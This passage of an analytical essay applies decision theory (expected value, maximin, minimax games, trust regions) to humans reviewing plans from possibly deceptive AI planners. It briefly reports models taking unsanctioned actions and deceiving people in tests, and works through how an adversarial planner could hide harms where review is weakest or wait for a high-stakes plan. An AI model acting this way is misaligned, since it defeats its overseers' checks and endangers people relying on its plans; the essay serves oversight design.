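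Suppose a reviewer runs error checks on 100 plans from one planner. If the planner is fallible and its mistakes are independent, she gets 7,950 points on average, and usually between about 6,900 and 9,000. If the planner is adversarial, she loses about 900,000 points on average. The table compares this situation, with $p$ at 0.5%, with a hypothetical one in which each plan comes from a separate planner with its own 0.5% chance of being adversarial.

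| 100 plans with an error check | Separate planners | One model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average total | 3,409 | 3,409 |
| Chance that no plan is adversarial | 61% | 99.5% |
| Chance that all the plans are adversarial | practically zero | 0.5% |

The averages are equal, so a reviewer who adds up expected values will treat the two cases alike. She should do so only if the total harm is the sum of the separate losses. A country might recover from one sabotaged power station but not from a hundred at once. In that case the hundredth harm is worse than the first, and the utilities should reflect this. She should then be more cautious when one model writes all the plans, even under the expected value rule.

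It helps the reviewer that the plans come from the same model, because catching one deliberate harm tells her something about all the other plans, and she can stop using the model. An error check catches 10% of hidden harms, so on average nine would get past her before she caught the first, and she would lose 90,000 points instead of 900,000. Adversarial review catches 60%, so on average fewer than one would get past her. These figures assume that she can tell a deliberate harm from an honest mistake, and that each harm has the same independent chance of being found. If the planner knows of a kind of harm that her method can't detect, all hundred harms may be of that kind.

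The evidence suggests that copies of a model share a disposition but do not always behave identically. In AISI's live-internet incident, one model accounted for nearly all the unsanctioned actions, yet most of the 122 runs had none. Astra completed its simulated attack in under a third of runs. The copies may share a tendency that appears only under certain conditions, so, unlike in the worked example, some of an adversarial planner's plans could be harmless. Using models from several developers would spread the risk somewhat, although models with similar training could share a fault.

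### Whether there is a probability to estimate

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that Knightian uncertainty, in which probabilities cannot be measured, is real. It may arise because an event is new or unrepeatable, or because the parts of a system interact in ways that nobody can predict. He suggests AI as a possible case. He sees no basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability that AI will produce horrific harm in the next 50 years. There are no relevant frequencies to count, and there is little evidence for updating an initial degree of belief.

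Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that a reviewer's choices imply a probability anyway. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction on these grounds. Following Savage, he thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. In the worked example, a reviewer who runs an error check acts as if $p$ were below 0.56%, and one who declines acts as if it were above 1.27%. She has to choose a posture whether or not she names a number, and naming it at least lets her check it against her other decisions.

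Sunstein accepts that choices can reveal subjective probabilities, but denies that this removes the uncertainty. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers. The philosopher Jon Elster made a similar point about a political scientist asked whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could give a probability, but nobody would think of acting on it.

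The Bayesian inference also works only for people who already maximise expected utility. A maximin reviewer declines the plan whether she thinks the planner is probably honest or probably not, so her choice doesn't reveal her $p$. Developers' precautions are similarly ambiguous. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI monitors everything the model does internally, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The company may think misalignment is fairly likely, or very unlikely but extremely harmful.

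A reviewer who has to act can't avoid treating deception as more or less likely, as the Bayesians say. But their argument would apply even if she had no evidence, so it doesn't show that her number is a good one. The tests and ratings do give her some evidence, though not enough to justify a single figure such as 0.8%. They make it unreasonable to set $p$ at zero, since models have deceived third parties in simulations and acted against real people without permission. They also count against a very high $p$ for current models, because much of the known misbehaviour seems aimed at finishing a task, and the sabotage tests found no unprompted sabotage. And they help her compare planners, for example by giving her a reason to trust a model less if it tends to omit known obstacles.

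The evidence supports a wide range of estimates for the chance of deception, and the ends of that range are themselves matters of judgement. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and thinks it is much more common in regulation than pure uncertainty. A range can be enough to settle a decision. He points out that if a regulation costs \$100 million and its benefits are somewhere between \$150 million and \$5 billion, the government should go ahead without knowing where in that range the benefits fall.

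Suppose the reviewer concludes that $p$ for her planner is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. What she should do then depends on how much harm the plan could hide:

| Hidden harm | Adversarial review is best between | Best posture if $p$ is from 0.1% to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1,000 | 5.4% and 11% | Error check |
| −10,000 | 0.56% and 1.27% | Error check, adversarial review or declining |
| −100,000 | 0.056% and 0.13% | Declining, or adversarial review if $p$ is below 0.13% |

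For the smallest harm, the best posture is the same across the whole range, and for the largest, it is the same across nearly all of it. A plan that could hide a harm of 10,000 is the difficult case, because the range includes both break-even points. For that plan, she needs a better estimate or a rule that can work with the range itself.

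## Choosing by the worst case, and when that is reasonable

Maximin does not use $p$, so a reviewer can apply it even if she knows only that the chance of deception is between 0.1% and 5%. In the worked example, she would decline every plan, however small $p$ is. She would still decline if the plan were for curing a common disease and a good plan were worth a million points instead of 100. A reviewer who followed expected value would accept that plan even if she were 90% sure that the planner was adversarial.

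Few people would accept maximin as a general policy, and its best-known defence supports it only under certain conditions.

### From statistics to the theory of justice

Maximin came into decision theory through the statistician Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, he treated testing hypotheses and estimating quantities as special cases of one general decision problem in a 1939 paper. Suppose a factory must accept or reject a batch of parts after testing a few of them, without knowing what share of the batch is defective. For each possible share, a statistician can work out the average loss from a given procedure, which Wald called its risk. One of his solutions was to choose the procedure whose highest risk across all the possible shares is lowest. This rule, called minimax, is maximin stated in losses instead of payoffs.

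Wald averaged over the samples that might be drawn but not over the unknown state of the batch. The worked example also averages within each column but not across the two columns. The encyclopedia entry *Wald, Abraham* notes that historians disagree about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games, in which a real opponent gains from the player's losses.

The economist John Harsanyi wrote in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin and related rules were the prevailing approach to decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. Most economists turned to expected utility with subjective probabilities after they noticed that the earlier rules often recommended unacceptable decisions.

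The philosopher John Rawls revived maximin in 1971 with *A Theory of Justice*. In the revised edition (Rawls, 1999), he asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents or social position. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties, then allow inequalities only if these also benefited the worst-off. He says someone would choose the same principles if an enemy were going to assign him his place in society. But Rawls does not want the choosers to believe in this enemy, because having no information is different from having false information. A reviewer who follows maximin likewise prepares for an adversarial planner without having to believe that she faces one.

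### The better job in Chicago

Harsanyi objects to maximin with an everyday case. A man in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job he must fly out at once. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, while the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, he must therefore stay because of an accident he thinks extremely unlikely, however safe the flight and however much he wants the job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi adds, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge. He attributes the problem to maximin's violation of continuity, the axiom it also violates in plan review.

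Rawls had already conceded a good deal of this. In his own example, one option pays either 0 or $n$, and another pays either $1/n$ or 1. If $n$ is 1,000, the first pays nothing or 1,000, and the second pays 0.001 or 1. Maximin favours the second option for every $n$, and Rawls accepts that this becomes irrational when $n$ is large enough. He says that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide" for choices under uncertainty. He defends it only for situations with three special features, which he borrows from the economist William Fellner:

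- The chooser does not know the probabilities, or has only very unreliable estimates of them.
- She cares very little for anything she might gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options could have results that she can hardly accept.

According to Rawls, these features work best in combination, and the case for maximin is clearest when all three are present to the highest degree. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he also separated the rule for choosing under uncertainty from the principle that a society should favour its worst-off members, and offered reasons for the principle that do not depend on the rule. An objection to maximin as a decision rule is therefore not automatically an objection to his view of justice.

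The man in New York does not meet Rawls's conditions, because he knows roughly how safe planes are and cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi also claimed more generally that maximin gives reasonable advice only when expected utility would do about as well, and that expected utility is right whenever the two rules differ greatly. The case does not settle this claim, but if it is true, there is no reason to prefer maximin to expected utility, even under Rawls's conditions.

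### Realistic threats

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle in 2006. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's opening example. Option A will either pay you \$100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you \$50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, B looks like the sensible choice. Gardiner thinks that climate change has the same structure, because its harms are hard to predict and possibly catastrophic, while the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable. Sunstein doubts that the cost is manageable, since a country that cut emissions as fast as maximin requires would probably face much higher energy prices and more unemployment and poverty.

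Gardiner also requires that the threats be realistic. Otherwise, a reviewer would have to reject a plan for a bakery because someone could imagine it starting a nuclear war. The requirement rules out few threats when an AI plans a power grid, because existing models have deceived people in simulations and a grid offers many ways to do damage, but it rules out many more when the AI plans a staff rota.

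A critic can reply that calling a threat unrealistic already means giving it a low probability. Phillips-Robins (*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, 2022) adds that the cut-off would have to vary with the harm. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory was not. He argues that someone who can set such cut-offs might as well use the numbers to weigh costs and benefits. Sunstein sees the puzzle too, but suggests that people can sometimes tell that a probability is trivial without knowing much else about it. That seems right for a reviewer, who may be able to rule out the bakery war without being able to tell whether her planner's $p$ is 0.1% or 5%.

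In *There is no core to precaution*, the philosopher Mariam Thalos (2009) draws on navigation to argue that precaution consists of many practices, suited to different stages of dealing with a problem, and that no single decision rule captures them. A ship's captain might study the chart before leaving, slow down in fog and keep the lifeboats ready, and it would be odd to ask which of these was the strongest precaution. A reviewer could similarly ask for a plan in smaller stages, try the first stage somewhere that limits the damage, or insist on a way to reverse it.

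Steps like these would change the numbers in the worked example's table. A trial that limited the hidden harm to 1,000 would make an error check the best posture by expected value for any $p$ below 5.4%. Maximin is only a way to choose among the rows already in the table, so Thalos has a point that a reviewer who starts with the rule may skip the more useful work. The objection is weaker once she has done that work and still has to decide.

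### Whether the reviewer lacks usable probabilities

Rawls's choosers have no basis for estimating how likely any kind of society is, and can't even list the possibilities. The reviewer is better informed because she has test results, incident reports and the plan itself, even if these leave her with a wide range for $p$.

Where the range lies matters more than how wide it is. Suppose she is confident that $p$ is between 0.02% and 0.05%. An error check has the highest expected value throughout that range, but under maximin she would still decline. Economists have long objected that the rule assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein answers that this objection fails when the chooser has no probabilities, but he accepts that it could hold in a case like this one, where every probability in the range is small.

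At the other end, if she is confident that $p$ is between 2% and 20%, she should decline under both rules, so she can use maximin as a shortcut. The hard case is still a range that includes the break-even points, such as 0.1% to 5%. Her ignorance is then a reason to distrust a calculation based on a single figure, but not a reason to consider only the top of the range or only the worst column.

A person who avoids risk may give bad outcomes extra weight even when she knows exactly how likely they are. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance supports such arguments better than dislike of unknown probabilities does. The paper also describes versions that give the worst case more weight without ignoring the other outcomes.

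### When forgone benefits matter little

If the planner is honest, a reviewer loses 79.5 points for each plan they decline. Over 126 plans, they lose slightly more than the 10,000 points they would lose from one hidden harm. A reviewer who considers each plan separately may think each loss is small and never notice the total.

Whether she can accept such a loss depends on what the plans are for. Giving up an AI's plan for rearranging a warehouse matters little if the existing arrangement works nearly as well, but giving up a plan for producing a vaccine means that people who would have lived will die. Phillips-Robins describes a regulator with a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts put the chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger at 0.001%. If the danger would harm five million people, the expected number harmed is 50, yet a regulator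 following maximin would reject the drug.

There is also a question of what it means to care little about gains. Payoffs in the worked example are utilities, so a reviewer who cares little about a good plan should give it a small number. Suppose she values it at 10 instead of 100 and leaves everything else unchanged. With a fallible planner, an error check is then worth

$$0.855 \times 10 - 4 - 2 = 2.55.$$

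Under expected value, she should decline whenever $p$ is above about 0.028%, or 1 in 3,500. If she values a good plan at only 1, the error check is worth −5.1 even when the planner is certainly honest, so she should decline whatever $p$ is. This supports Harsanyi, because when the gains matter less, expected value leads to the same choice as maximin more often, and a reviewer has less need of a special rule to reach it.

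Maximin could still save her some trouble in such cases, because she can see without working out $p$ that the gains are trivial. But Sunstein reports the objection that the argument for the rule is then trivial too, since anybody would pay \$1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe. People disagree about cases where protection is expensive, and those cases don't meet the condition that the gains be trivial.

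Sunstein proposes comparing the sizes of the payoffs even when their probabilities are unknown. He would ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much the chooser loses by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring \$2 billion a year or cost \$10 million, with unknown probabilities. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably allow it if \$10 million is not a large loss. He finds maximin much more attractive when the downside is far worse and the lost gains are modest.

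This is more sensible than looking at the worst outcome alone, but it again requires a rough estimate of $p$. In the worked example, declining gives up 79.5 points to avoid an average loss of 9,002 from an error check, about 113 times as much. That ratio is easily large enough to justify declining if the chance of an adversarial planner is around 1 in 50, but far too small if the chance is around 1 in 5,000. A reviewer who considers it large enough is implicitly assuming that $p$ is not much smaller than 1%.

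### When declining is safe

Rawls's conditions also assume that maximin secures a minimum the chooser can live with. Kaufman (2013) reports in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice* that critics find Rawls's account of this minimum imprecise. For the reviewer, the minimum is whatever happens if people carry on without the AI's plan.

Sometimes the result of declining an AI's advice is well known. A town that has run its water system for decades can decline an AI's redesign and expect the old pipes to work next month much as they did last month. Officials in a country with an unfamiliar epidemic may have a human plan, but they cannot say that its worst result is tolerable. The value of 0 for declining in the worked example fits the town much better than the country.

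Declining a redesign may also become riskier from one year to the next, if the town's pipes are decaying or other towns use AI plans to draw more from the same river. A reviewer therefore has to check whether declining is still safe each time she relies on it.

Suppose now that a disaster would cause a loss of 10,000. Any AI plan would avert it, but one from an adversarial planner would also cause a hidden harm of the same size. Declining the AI's plan means relying on the human plan, which might fail to avert the disaster. The table shows the worst outcome of each posture.

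| Review posture | Worst outcome in the original example | Worst outcome when declining is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Error check | −10,002 | −10,002 |
| Adversarial review | −10,015 | −10,015 |
| Decline | 0 | −10,000 |

Maximin now ranks accepting the plan unread and declining it outright as equally good, and both forms of review as worse. A review can miss the hidden harm, or it can reject the plan and leave people with a human plan that fails. Either way, they suffer the same disaster and have also spent resources on the review.

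Averaging within columns, which dealt with a similar oddity in the original example, does not help if the reviewer has no probability for the human plan failing, because she then has to treat that failure as another unknown state. In the column where the planner is adversarial and the human plan fails, every option loses at least 10,000, whether or not the review catches the harm. The averages in that column are −10,000, −10,002, −10,015 and −10,000, the same as in the table.

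Even a review that caught every hidden harm at a cost of 15 would rank below accepting the plan unread, because the human plan might fail after the reviewer had rejected the AI's. Maximin compares only how bad each option's worst outcome is, not how likely it is. Making the worst outcome less likely but still possible therefore does not improve an option's ranking, and even the smallest cost lowers it. Phillips-Robins concludes that maximin offers no guidance on pandemics, because no policy can rule out the worst one. In this example it does offer guidance, which is to avoid the cost of the precautions.

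A defender of maximin could break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, as Rawls sometimes compares societies by their second-worst-off members when the worst-off do equally well. The next-worst outcome is −200 for accepting and 0 for declining, so declining would win. Both reviews would still rank at the bottom because their worst outcomes are worse.

The rule works better if the reviewer knows how often the human plan fails. Suppose it fails one time in ten, so declining is worth −1,000 on average.

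| Review posture | Expected payoff, fallible planner | Expected payoff, adversarial planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 70 | −10,000 |
| Error check | −45.5 | −9,102 |
| Adversarial review | −268.5 | −4,615 |
| Decline | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Maximin, applied to these averages, again declines for every $p$ above zero. Expected value now favours accepting the plan unread when $p$ is below 5.9%, adversarial review when it is between 5.9% and 16.8%, and declining when it is higher. Accepting becomes so attractive because each good plan that a review wrongly rejects costs far more than before. (A real reviewer in an emergency would probably repair a flawed plan instead of rejecting it, which the example does not allow, so the figures are too hard on review.)

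If her range for $p$ is 0.1% to 5%, expected value favors using the plan at every value in that range, while maximin favors not using it. Her doubts about $p$ therefore don't justify maximin here. The condition about an acceptable minimum has also failed, so Rawls would not recommend maximin to her either.

### From regulating AI to reviewing one plan

Most recent arguments for maximin concern governments deciding whether to regulate a technology. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. (The abstract on the journal's page has the milder "not a good idea".) He names four conditions under which the rule is still attractive.

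Choosing by the worst case can be reasonable when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, as when a reviewer puts $p$ at 5% and the possible harm at 10,000. It can also be reasonable when they are highly improbable but so bad that eliminating them still makes sense in terms of expected value, as when $p$ is 0.2% and the harm could be 100,000. In both cases an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits already favors declining, as Harsanyi would predict.

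The third condition is a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme outcomes are more probable than people usually expect. Suppose that 99 in 100 hidden harms do 1,000 points of damage, but the hundredth does 1,000,000. The average is 10,990, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the rare case. A reviewer who based her estimate on the harms discovered so far might have seen only the common kind and set the figure at 1,000. This is a good reason to look hard at extreme cases, but she can account for them by correcting her estimate of the average and still decide by expected value.

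That leaves Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, as the condition under which maximin might be needed because expected value cannot guide the choice. Sunstein warns that with either fat tails or Knightian uncertainty, the choice is difficult if eliminating the danger means giving up very large gains. A new technology may have an unknown chance of producing what he calls miracles, the very good counterparts of the worst cases. In his later essay, he would accept strong protective measures against AI and other dangers when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. But he denies that any simple rule settles the hardest cases.

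In the 2024 Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits a precautionary maximin strategy. He is answering writers who say governments should not act on AI catastrophes whose probability nobody can measure. He argues that governments have long acted on risks they could only estimate roughly, including pandemics and climate change, and that waiting for exact figures would be reckless when most experts warn of disaster.

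That is a strong answer to the demand for exact figures, but it doesn't show that the figures are useless. Tokson cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He also argues that people can estimate such risks by looking at past alignment failures and at species driven to extinction by more capable ones. If a 10% chance of extinction is roughly right, expected value already supports a great deal of regulation. His case therefore fits the first of Sunstein's conditions better than the last.

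Although Tokson appeals to maximin, the measures he supports are also milder than it requires. They impose a moderate burden to reduce a serious risk. For example, he praises a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Such requirements might make a catastrophe less likely, but not impossible. Judged only by its worst outcome, such a law is therefore no better than having no law, and developers have the added burden of complying with it.

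Some of his argument also applies to reviewing a single plan. A reviewer should not ignore possible deception merely because she cannot measure $p$, just as a government should not ignore possible catastrophe. If the plan could do damage on a national scale, and she is acting for people who never agreed to the risk, she also has a duty to choose in a way she can justify to them, as Rawls stresses.

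Other parts do not carry over so easily. An argument about AI as a whole concerns the worst that any system might do, but most single plans could do far less harm. The possibility that AI might destroy humanity is a poor reason to reject an AI's plan for a bus timetable. A reviewer can also examine the plan and ask for a smaller first stage, while lawmakers have to write rules for systems that don't exist yet.

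A safety requirement also lets people keep most of the benefits of AI, while declining a plan gives up everything that plan would have achieved over the human one. A reviewer who applies maximin to every plan bans the AI planner in practice, a much stronger measure than the ones Tokson supports. Sunstein imagines a society that pays to eliminate each of a long list of possible catastrophes and then has nothing left for very serious dangers with a 90% chance of occurring. A reviewer who turned down every AI plan for hospitals, flood defences and food supplies could leave her country in a similar position.

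The case for regulating AI therefore supports requiring careful review of plans that could do great harm, but not declining them all. Maximin suits a narrower set of plans, those for which the human alternative is safe and nearly as good, the possible harm is intolerable, and the reviewer has no convincing reason to think that $p$ is tiny. A plan to redesign a working water system to save a little money might qualify. Expected value would usually favor declining such a plan too, so the reviewer loses little by using the simpler rule.

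## When the planner chooses its plan against the reviewer

Harsanyi's man in New York can use the ordinary accident rate because his decision to board a plane doesn't make it more likely to crash. An adversarial planner, however, can study how a reviewer checks plans and put the harm where she is least likely to look, so she should expect that planner to produce the worst case for her method.

### A harm in one of two places

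Suppose a plan for a water system covers the pumps and the chemical treatment. An adversarial planner has hidden a harm in one of these parts, and the reviewer has time to inspect only one. If she inspects the right part, she finds the harm.

| | Harm in the pumps | Harm in the treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect the pumps | Caught | Missed |
| Inspect the treatment | Missed | Caught |

If the reviewer always inspects the pumps and the planner knows it, the planner puts the harm in the treatment and she catches nothing. Always inspecting the treatment fails in the same way, and so does switching between them in a pattern the planner can work out. But if she tosses a coin before each inspection to decide which to inspect, she catches the harm half the time, wherever it is. This works even if the planner knows she uses a coin, as long as it can't find out how the coin will land.

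The planner can also protect itself by flipping a coin. If it chooses the part at random, the reviewer can't catch the harm more than half the time. She can guarantee that she catches it half the time, and the planner can guarantee that she does no better. In his 1928 work on games, John von Neumann proved that the two players' best guarantees always match in this way if their interests are directly opposed, each has a finite number of options, and both can randomise and care about their average results. This is called the minimax theorem. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to guess what the planner expects her to do, and could publish her odds in advance and still catch the harm half the time.

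The best odds are uneven when one missed harm is worse than the other. Suppose the reviewer loses 10,000 if she misses a harm in the treatment and 5,000 if she misses one in the pumps. She should then inspect the treatment two times in three. If the planner uses the treatment, she misses the harm a third of the time, and if it uses the pumps, she misses it two-thirds of the time. Her average loss is about 3,333 either way. The planner's best odds are to use the treatment one time in three and the pumps, where the harm is smaller but she inspects less often, two times in three. This keeps her average loss at about 3,333 whichever she inspects.

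Randomising helps a reviewer only if something is trying to predict her, so it doesn't help against honest mistakes. If a fallible planner makes 70% of its mistakes in the pumps and the rest in the treatment, a reviewer who always inspects the pumps catches 70% of them, while one who tosses a coin to choose between the two catches 50%. Always inspecting the pumps doesn't make the planner err more often in the treatment. In general, someone who maximises expected value with fixed probabilities never gains by randomising, because at least one of the options she is choosing between must be as good as the mixture.

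Tossing a coin also has no value under the strictest version of maximin, because the reviewer's worst single outcome is a missed harm whether she tosses it or not. To see the benefit, she has to average over the coin's outcomes and assume the worst only about the planner's choice.

### Searching for a bad plan and stumbling on one

People who work on AI safety often assume the worst, for several reasons that are easy to confuse. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research tried to separate them in 2021, after noticing that he had been mixing up two of them.

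One reason for suspicion is that something is optimising against you. If ten clever people search an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, he expects the AI to find a trap that they miss. Another is that you are drawing from a pool that happens to contain many bad options. His example is the argument that training is likely to produce a deceptive system because there are more ways for a system to end up deceptive than reliably aligned. This argument doesn't assume that training is aimed at producing deception, so if half the systems it might produce were aligned, people would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

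The difference matters a great deal when bad options are rare. Suppose 1% of the plans a reviewer would approve contain a serious harm she would miss. A planner that chooses among those plans without regard to the harm gives her a bad one 1% of the time. An adversarial planner looks for the bad ones, and their rarity protects her only if the planner fails to find any. Shlegeris therefore rejects the argument that an AI is probably safe because only a small fraction of its possible actions would be devastating.

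A planner can exploit a reviewer's weaknesses without intending harm. If a developer trains it to write plans that people approve, it may learn to write plans with flaws they can't see. Its mistakes would then be concentrated where the review is weakest. The fallible planner in the worked example doesn't adapt to the reviewer in this way, so the example understates the risk from a planner that does.

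Shlegeris's other reasons have less to do with an opponent:

- Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a method that is safe under constant eavesdropping is also safe under less.
- A researcher may want to work where her effort changes the most. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, a small amount of progress adds about 25 times as much to it when the chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Someone who is optimistic overall should then prepare for worlds that are worse than she expects, and a pessimist should do the opposite.
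- Many unlikely failures can add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI's training data and corrupt it, but he can imagine perhaps a hundred failures about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would happen 63% of the time.
- People tend to be too optimistic about their plans, a point he credits to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt.

How to answer someone who calls a worst case far-fetched depends on the reason for considering it. The cryptographers' reason supports designing a review that would work against a clever opponent, but it isn't evidence that the planner is one, so it doesn't justify declining the plan. The argument about effort helps people choose research projects. The last two reasons justify raising an estimate that was too low, and the reviewer can then go on averaging. She has a reason to stop averaging only when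 she faces an opponent, and only over the things the opponent controls.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected to Shlegeris that most worst-case assumptions make a problem impossible to solve. He has used such assumptions himself, including in his doctoral thesis, but he thinks people have to be careful where they make them. In machine learning, for instance, nobody can promise good predictions if the data might follow any pattern. He was more hopeful about assumptions based on evidence from real systems, many of which he expected to hold even for much more advanced AI.

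If the reviewer assumes that an adversarial planner can get any harm past any review, she has set every detection rate to zero, and her only sensible choices are to decline or to hope that the planner is honest. That assumption may be accurate for a planner far beyond human ability, but as a general assumption it rules out every improvement in reviewing before anyone has tried it. Cryptographers usually assume that the eavesdropper knows the method but not the secret key. The reviewer could likewise assume that the planner knows her method and its weak points but can't predict how her coin will land.

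### The average detection rate and the lowest one

Suppose plans can contain ten kinds of flaw. The reviewer catches each of the first nine kinds 95% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time. The tenth might be a harm that appears only when two separate plans are both in operation. If the planner makes honest mistakes, evenly divided among the ten kinds, she will catch 86% of them. An adversarial planner that knows her record will use the tenth kind every time, so she will catch only 5% of its flaws.

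In the worked example, adversarial review caught 60% of hidden harms and the error check caught 10%. The table replaces these figures with 5% and 0%, the rates against a planner that knows where each method is weakest. Everything else stays the same.

| Review posture | Fallible planner | Adversarial planner, original rates | Adversarial planner, lowest rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error check | 79.5 | −9,002 | −10,002 |
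| Adversarial review | 51.5 | −4,015 | −9,515 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of the error check is now $79.5 - 10{,}081.5p$, which reaches zero when $p$ is 0.79%. Below that, the error check is the best posture, and above it the reviewer should decline. Adversarial review is never the best, because it beats the error check only when $p$ passes 5.4%, and by then both lose about 469 points on average, while declining loses nothing. A more suspicious review is worth doing only if it finds the harms that the reviewer has reason to suspect.

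Using the average detection rate, 86%, instead of the lowest would be a serious mistake. At 86%, adversarial review appears to be the best posture for any $p$ from 0.33% to 3.5%. If $p$ is 1%, the reviewer expects to gain about 37 points per plan, but she loses about 44 against a planner that knows about the tenth kind.

She can do better by shifting effort from the kinds of flaw she catches easily to the one she nearly always misses. Suppose this brings her detection rate to 60% for every kind, in honest and adversarial plans alike. Her average falls from 86% to 60%, so she misses more honest mistakes, and adversarial review of a fallible planner's plan is worth 44.5 instead of 51.5. But the planner no longer has a weak point to aim at. The table shows when adversarial review is the best posture under different assumptions, in all cases assuming that the error check catches no hidden harms.

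| What the reviewer assumes about hidden harms | Share caught | Adversarial review is best between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The planner picks a kind at random | 86% | 0.33% and 3.5% |
| She catches every kind equally often | 60% | 0.58% and 1.10% |
| The planner finds her weak point half the time | 46% | 0.61% and 0.93% |
| The planner always finds her weak point | 5% | never |

An adversarial planner might not know everything, as in the third row. It may never have seen her reviews, or it may misjudge which flaws she misses. Keeping her methods secret could help her, but she would have to be confident about what the planner knows. If she relies on the secret and it leaks, the last row applies again without her noticing.

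The reviewer's lowest catch rate is also harder to measure than her average. If colleagues plant 100 harms, ten of each kind, she gets a fairly good estimate of her average but poor estimates of the ten separate rates. Catching none of the ten harms of one kind is consistent with a true rate as high as 31%. Chance can also make her look weak at one kind when she is equally good at all of them. If her true rate were 60% for every kind, her worst score would still be 4 out of 10 or lower about 84% of the time. She should therefore test an apparent weak point again before rebuilding her method around it.

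### Pessimism about behaviour, probability for motives

These considerations suggest a rule with two levels. The reviewer uses a probability for whether the planner is adversarial, and assumes the worst about what an adversarial planner would do. If $h$ stands for the ways in which it could hide a harm, the value of a posture $a$ is

$$V(a) = (1-p)\,E[u(a)\mid \text{fallible}] + p\,\min_h E[u(a,h)].$$

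The 0.79% in the worked example comes from this formula, with the lowest detection rates supplying the minimum.

The rule treats whether the planner is adversarial differently from how an adversarial planner behaves, because only the behavior can respond to the reviewer. Training has already settled whether the planner is adversarial by the time its plan arrives, so choosing a lighter review doesn't make the planner more likely to be adversarial. But how an adversarial planner hides its harm, and when it acts, may well depend on the review it expects. The pessimistic part of the rule covers these choices, including a decision to wait for an important plan before deceiving anyone.

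Full maximin would apply the pessimism to both levels, so the reviewer would decline every plan. The two-level rule lets evidence about the planner affect her decision. It also gives her a reason to fix her weak points, whereas under full maximin she would decline whether her review caught 5% of hidden harms or 90%.

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out what this kind of rule implies for someone taking advice. In their model, an adviser knows something about the state of the world and sends a message to an agent, who then acts. With a known probability, the adviser is aligned and reports its beliefs truthfully. Otherwise it can send any message, and the agent judges each of her strategies by the message that would hurt her most. They stress that she need not think a misaligned AI wants to harm her; she just can't rule out anything it might say.

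They prove that the agent's best strategy is to set a trust region, a range of reports that she takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, she acts as if the adviser had reported a belief on the region's edge. For example, suppose the adviser reports how likely a statement is to be true. An honest adviser is equally likely to report any figure from 0 to 100%, and the agent's loss grows with the square of the error in the figure she acts on. If the adviser has a 10% chance of being misaligned, their equations give a trust region from 24% to 76%, so she treats a report of 99% as 76%. If the chance of misalignment is 1%, the region runs from 8% to 92%, and if it is 50% or more, she ignores the adviser.

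The reason is that a misaligned adviser does the most damage with extreme reports, such as saying that a statement is almost certainly true when it is probably false. Moderate reports then come only from an aligned adviser, so the agent can believe them. Extreme reports come from both, and the region's edges are set so that her confidence in a report beyond the edge is, on average, exactly what is warranted. Dworczak and Smolin also prove a minimax theorem for this setting. When the possible reports and the agent's private information are finite, she can guarantee herself as much as she would get if she knew the misaligned adviser's strategy in advance.

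Advice can be useful even when the adviser is probably misaligned. If there are ten equally likely possibilities and an aligned adviser would name the right one, a chance of alignment just above 10% is enough for the advice to carry some information. At exactly 10%, a misaligned adviser can cancel the information by naming each of the nine wrong answers equally often, but above 10%, even lying every time can't cancel it. But when the agent has only two actions and no information of her own, the best policy is nearly always to trust the adviser completely or ignore it, and she should ignore it if it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

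Thresholds like these are far higher than the 0.79% in the worked example. The agent in the model knows what each of her actions would lead to in each state of the world, so an adviser can mislead her only about which state she is in, whereas a plan can also mislead the reviewer about what the actions do. The size of the loss also differs. A hidden harm of 10,000 is 100 times the benefit of a good plan, and with such stakes a chance of misalignment near one half could not be acceptable.

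The rule doesn't remove the need for $p$ either. Dworczak and Smolin take the chance of alignment as given, and a reviewer who can say only that $p$ is between 0.1% and 5% can't tell whether it is above or below 0.79%.

### Deciding what an AI may see

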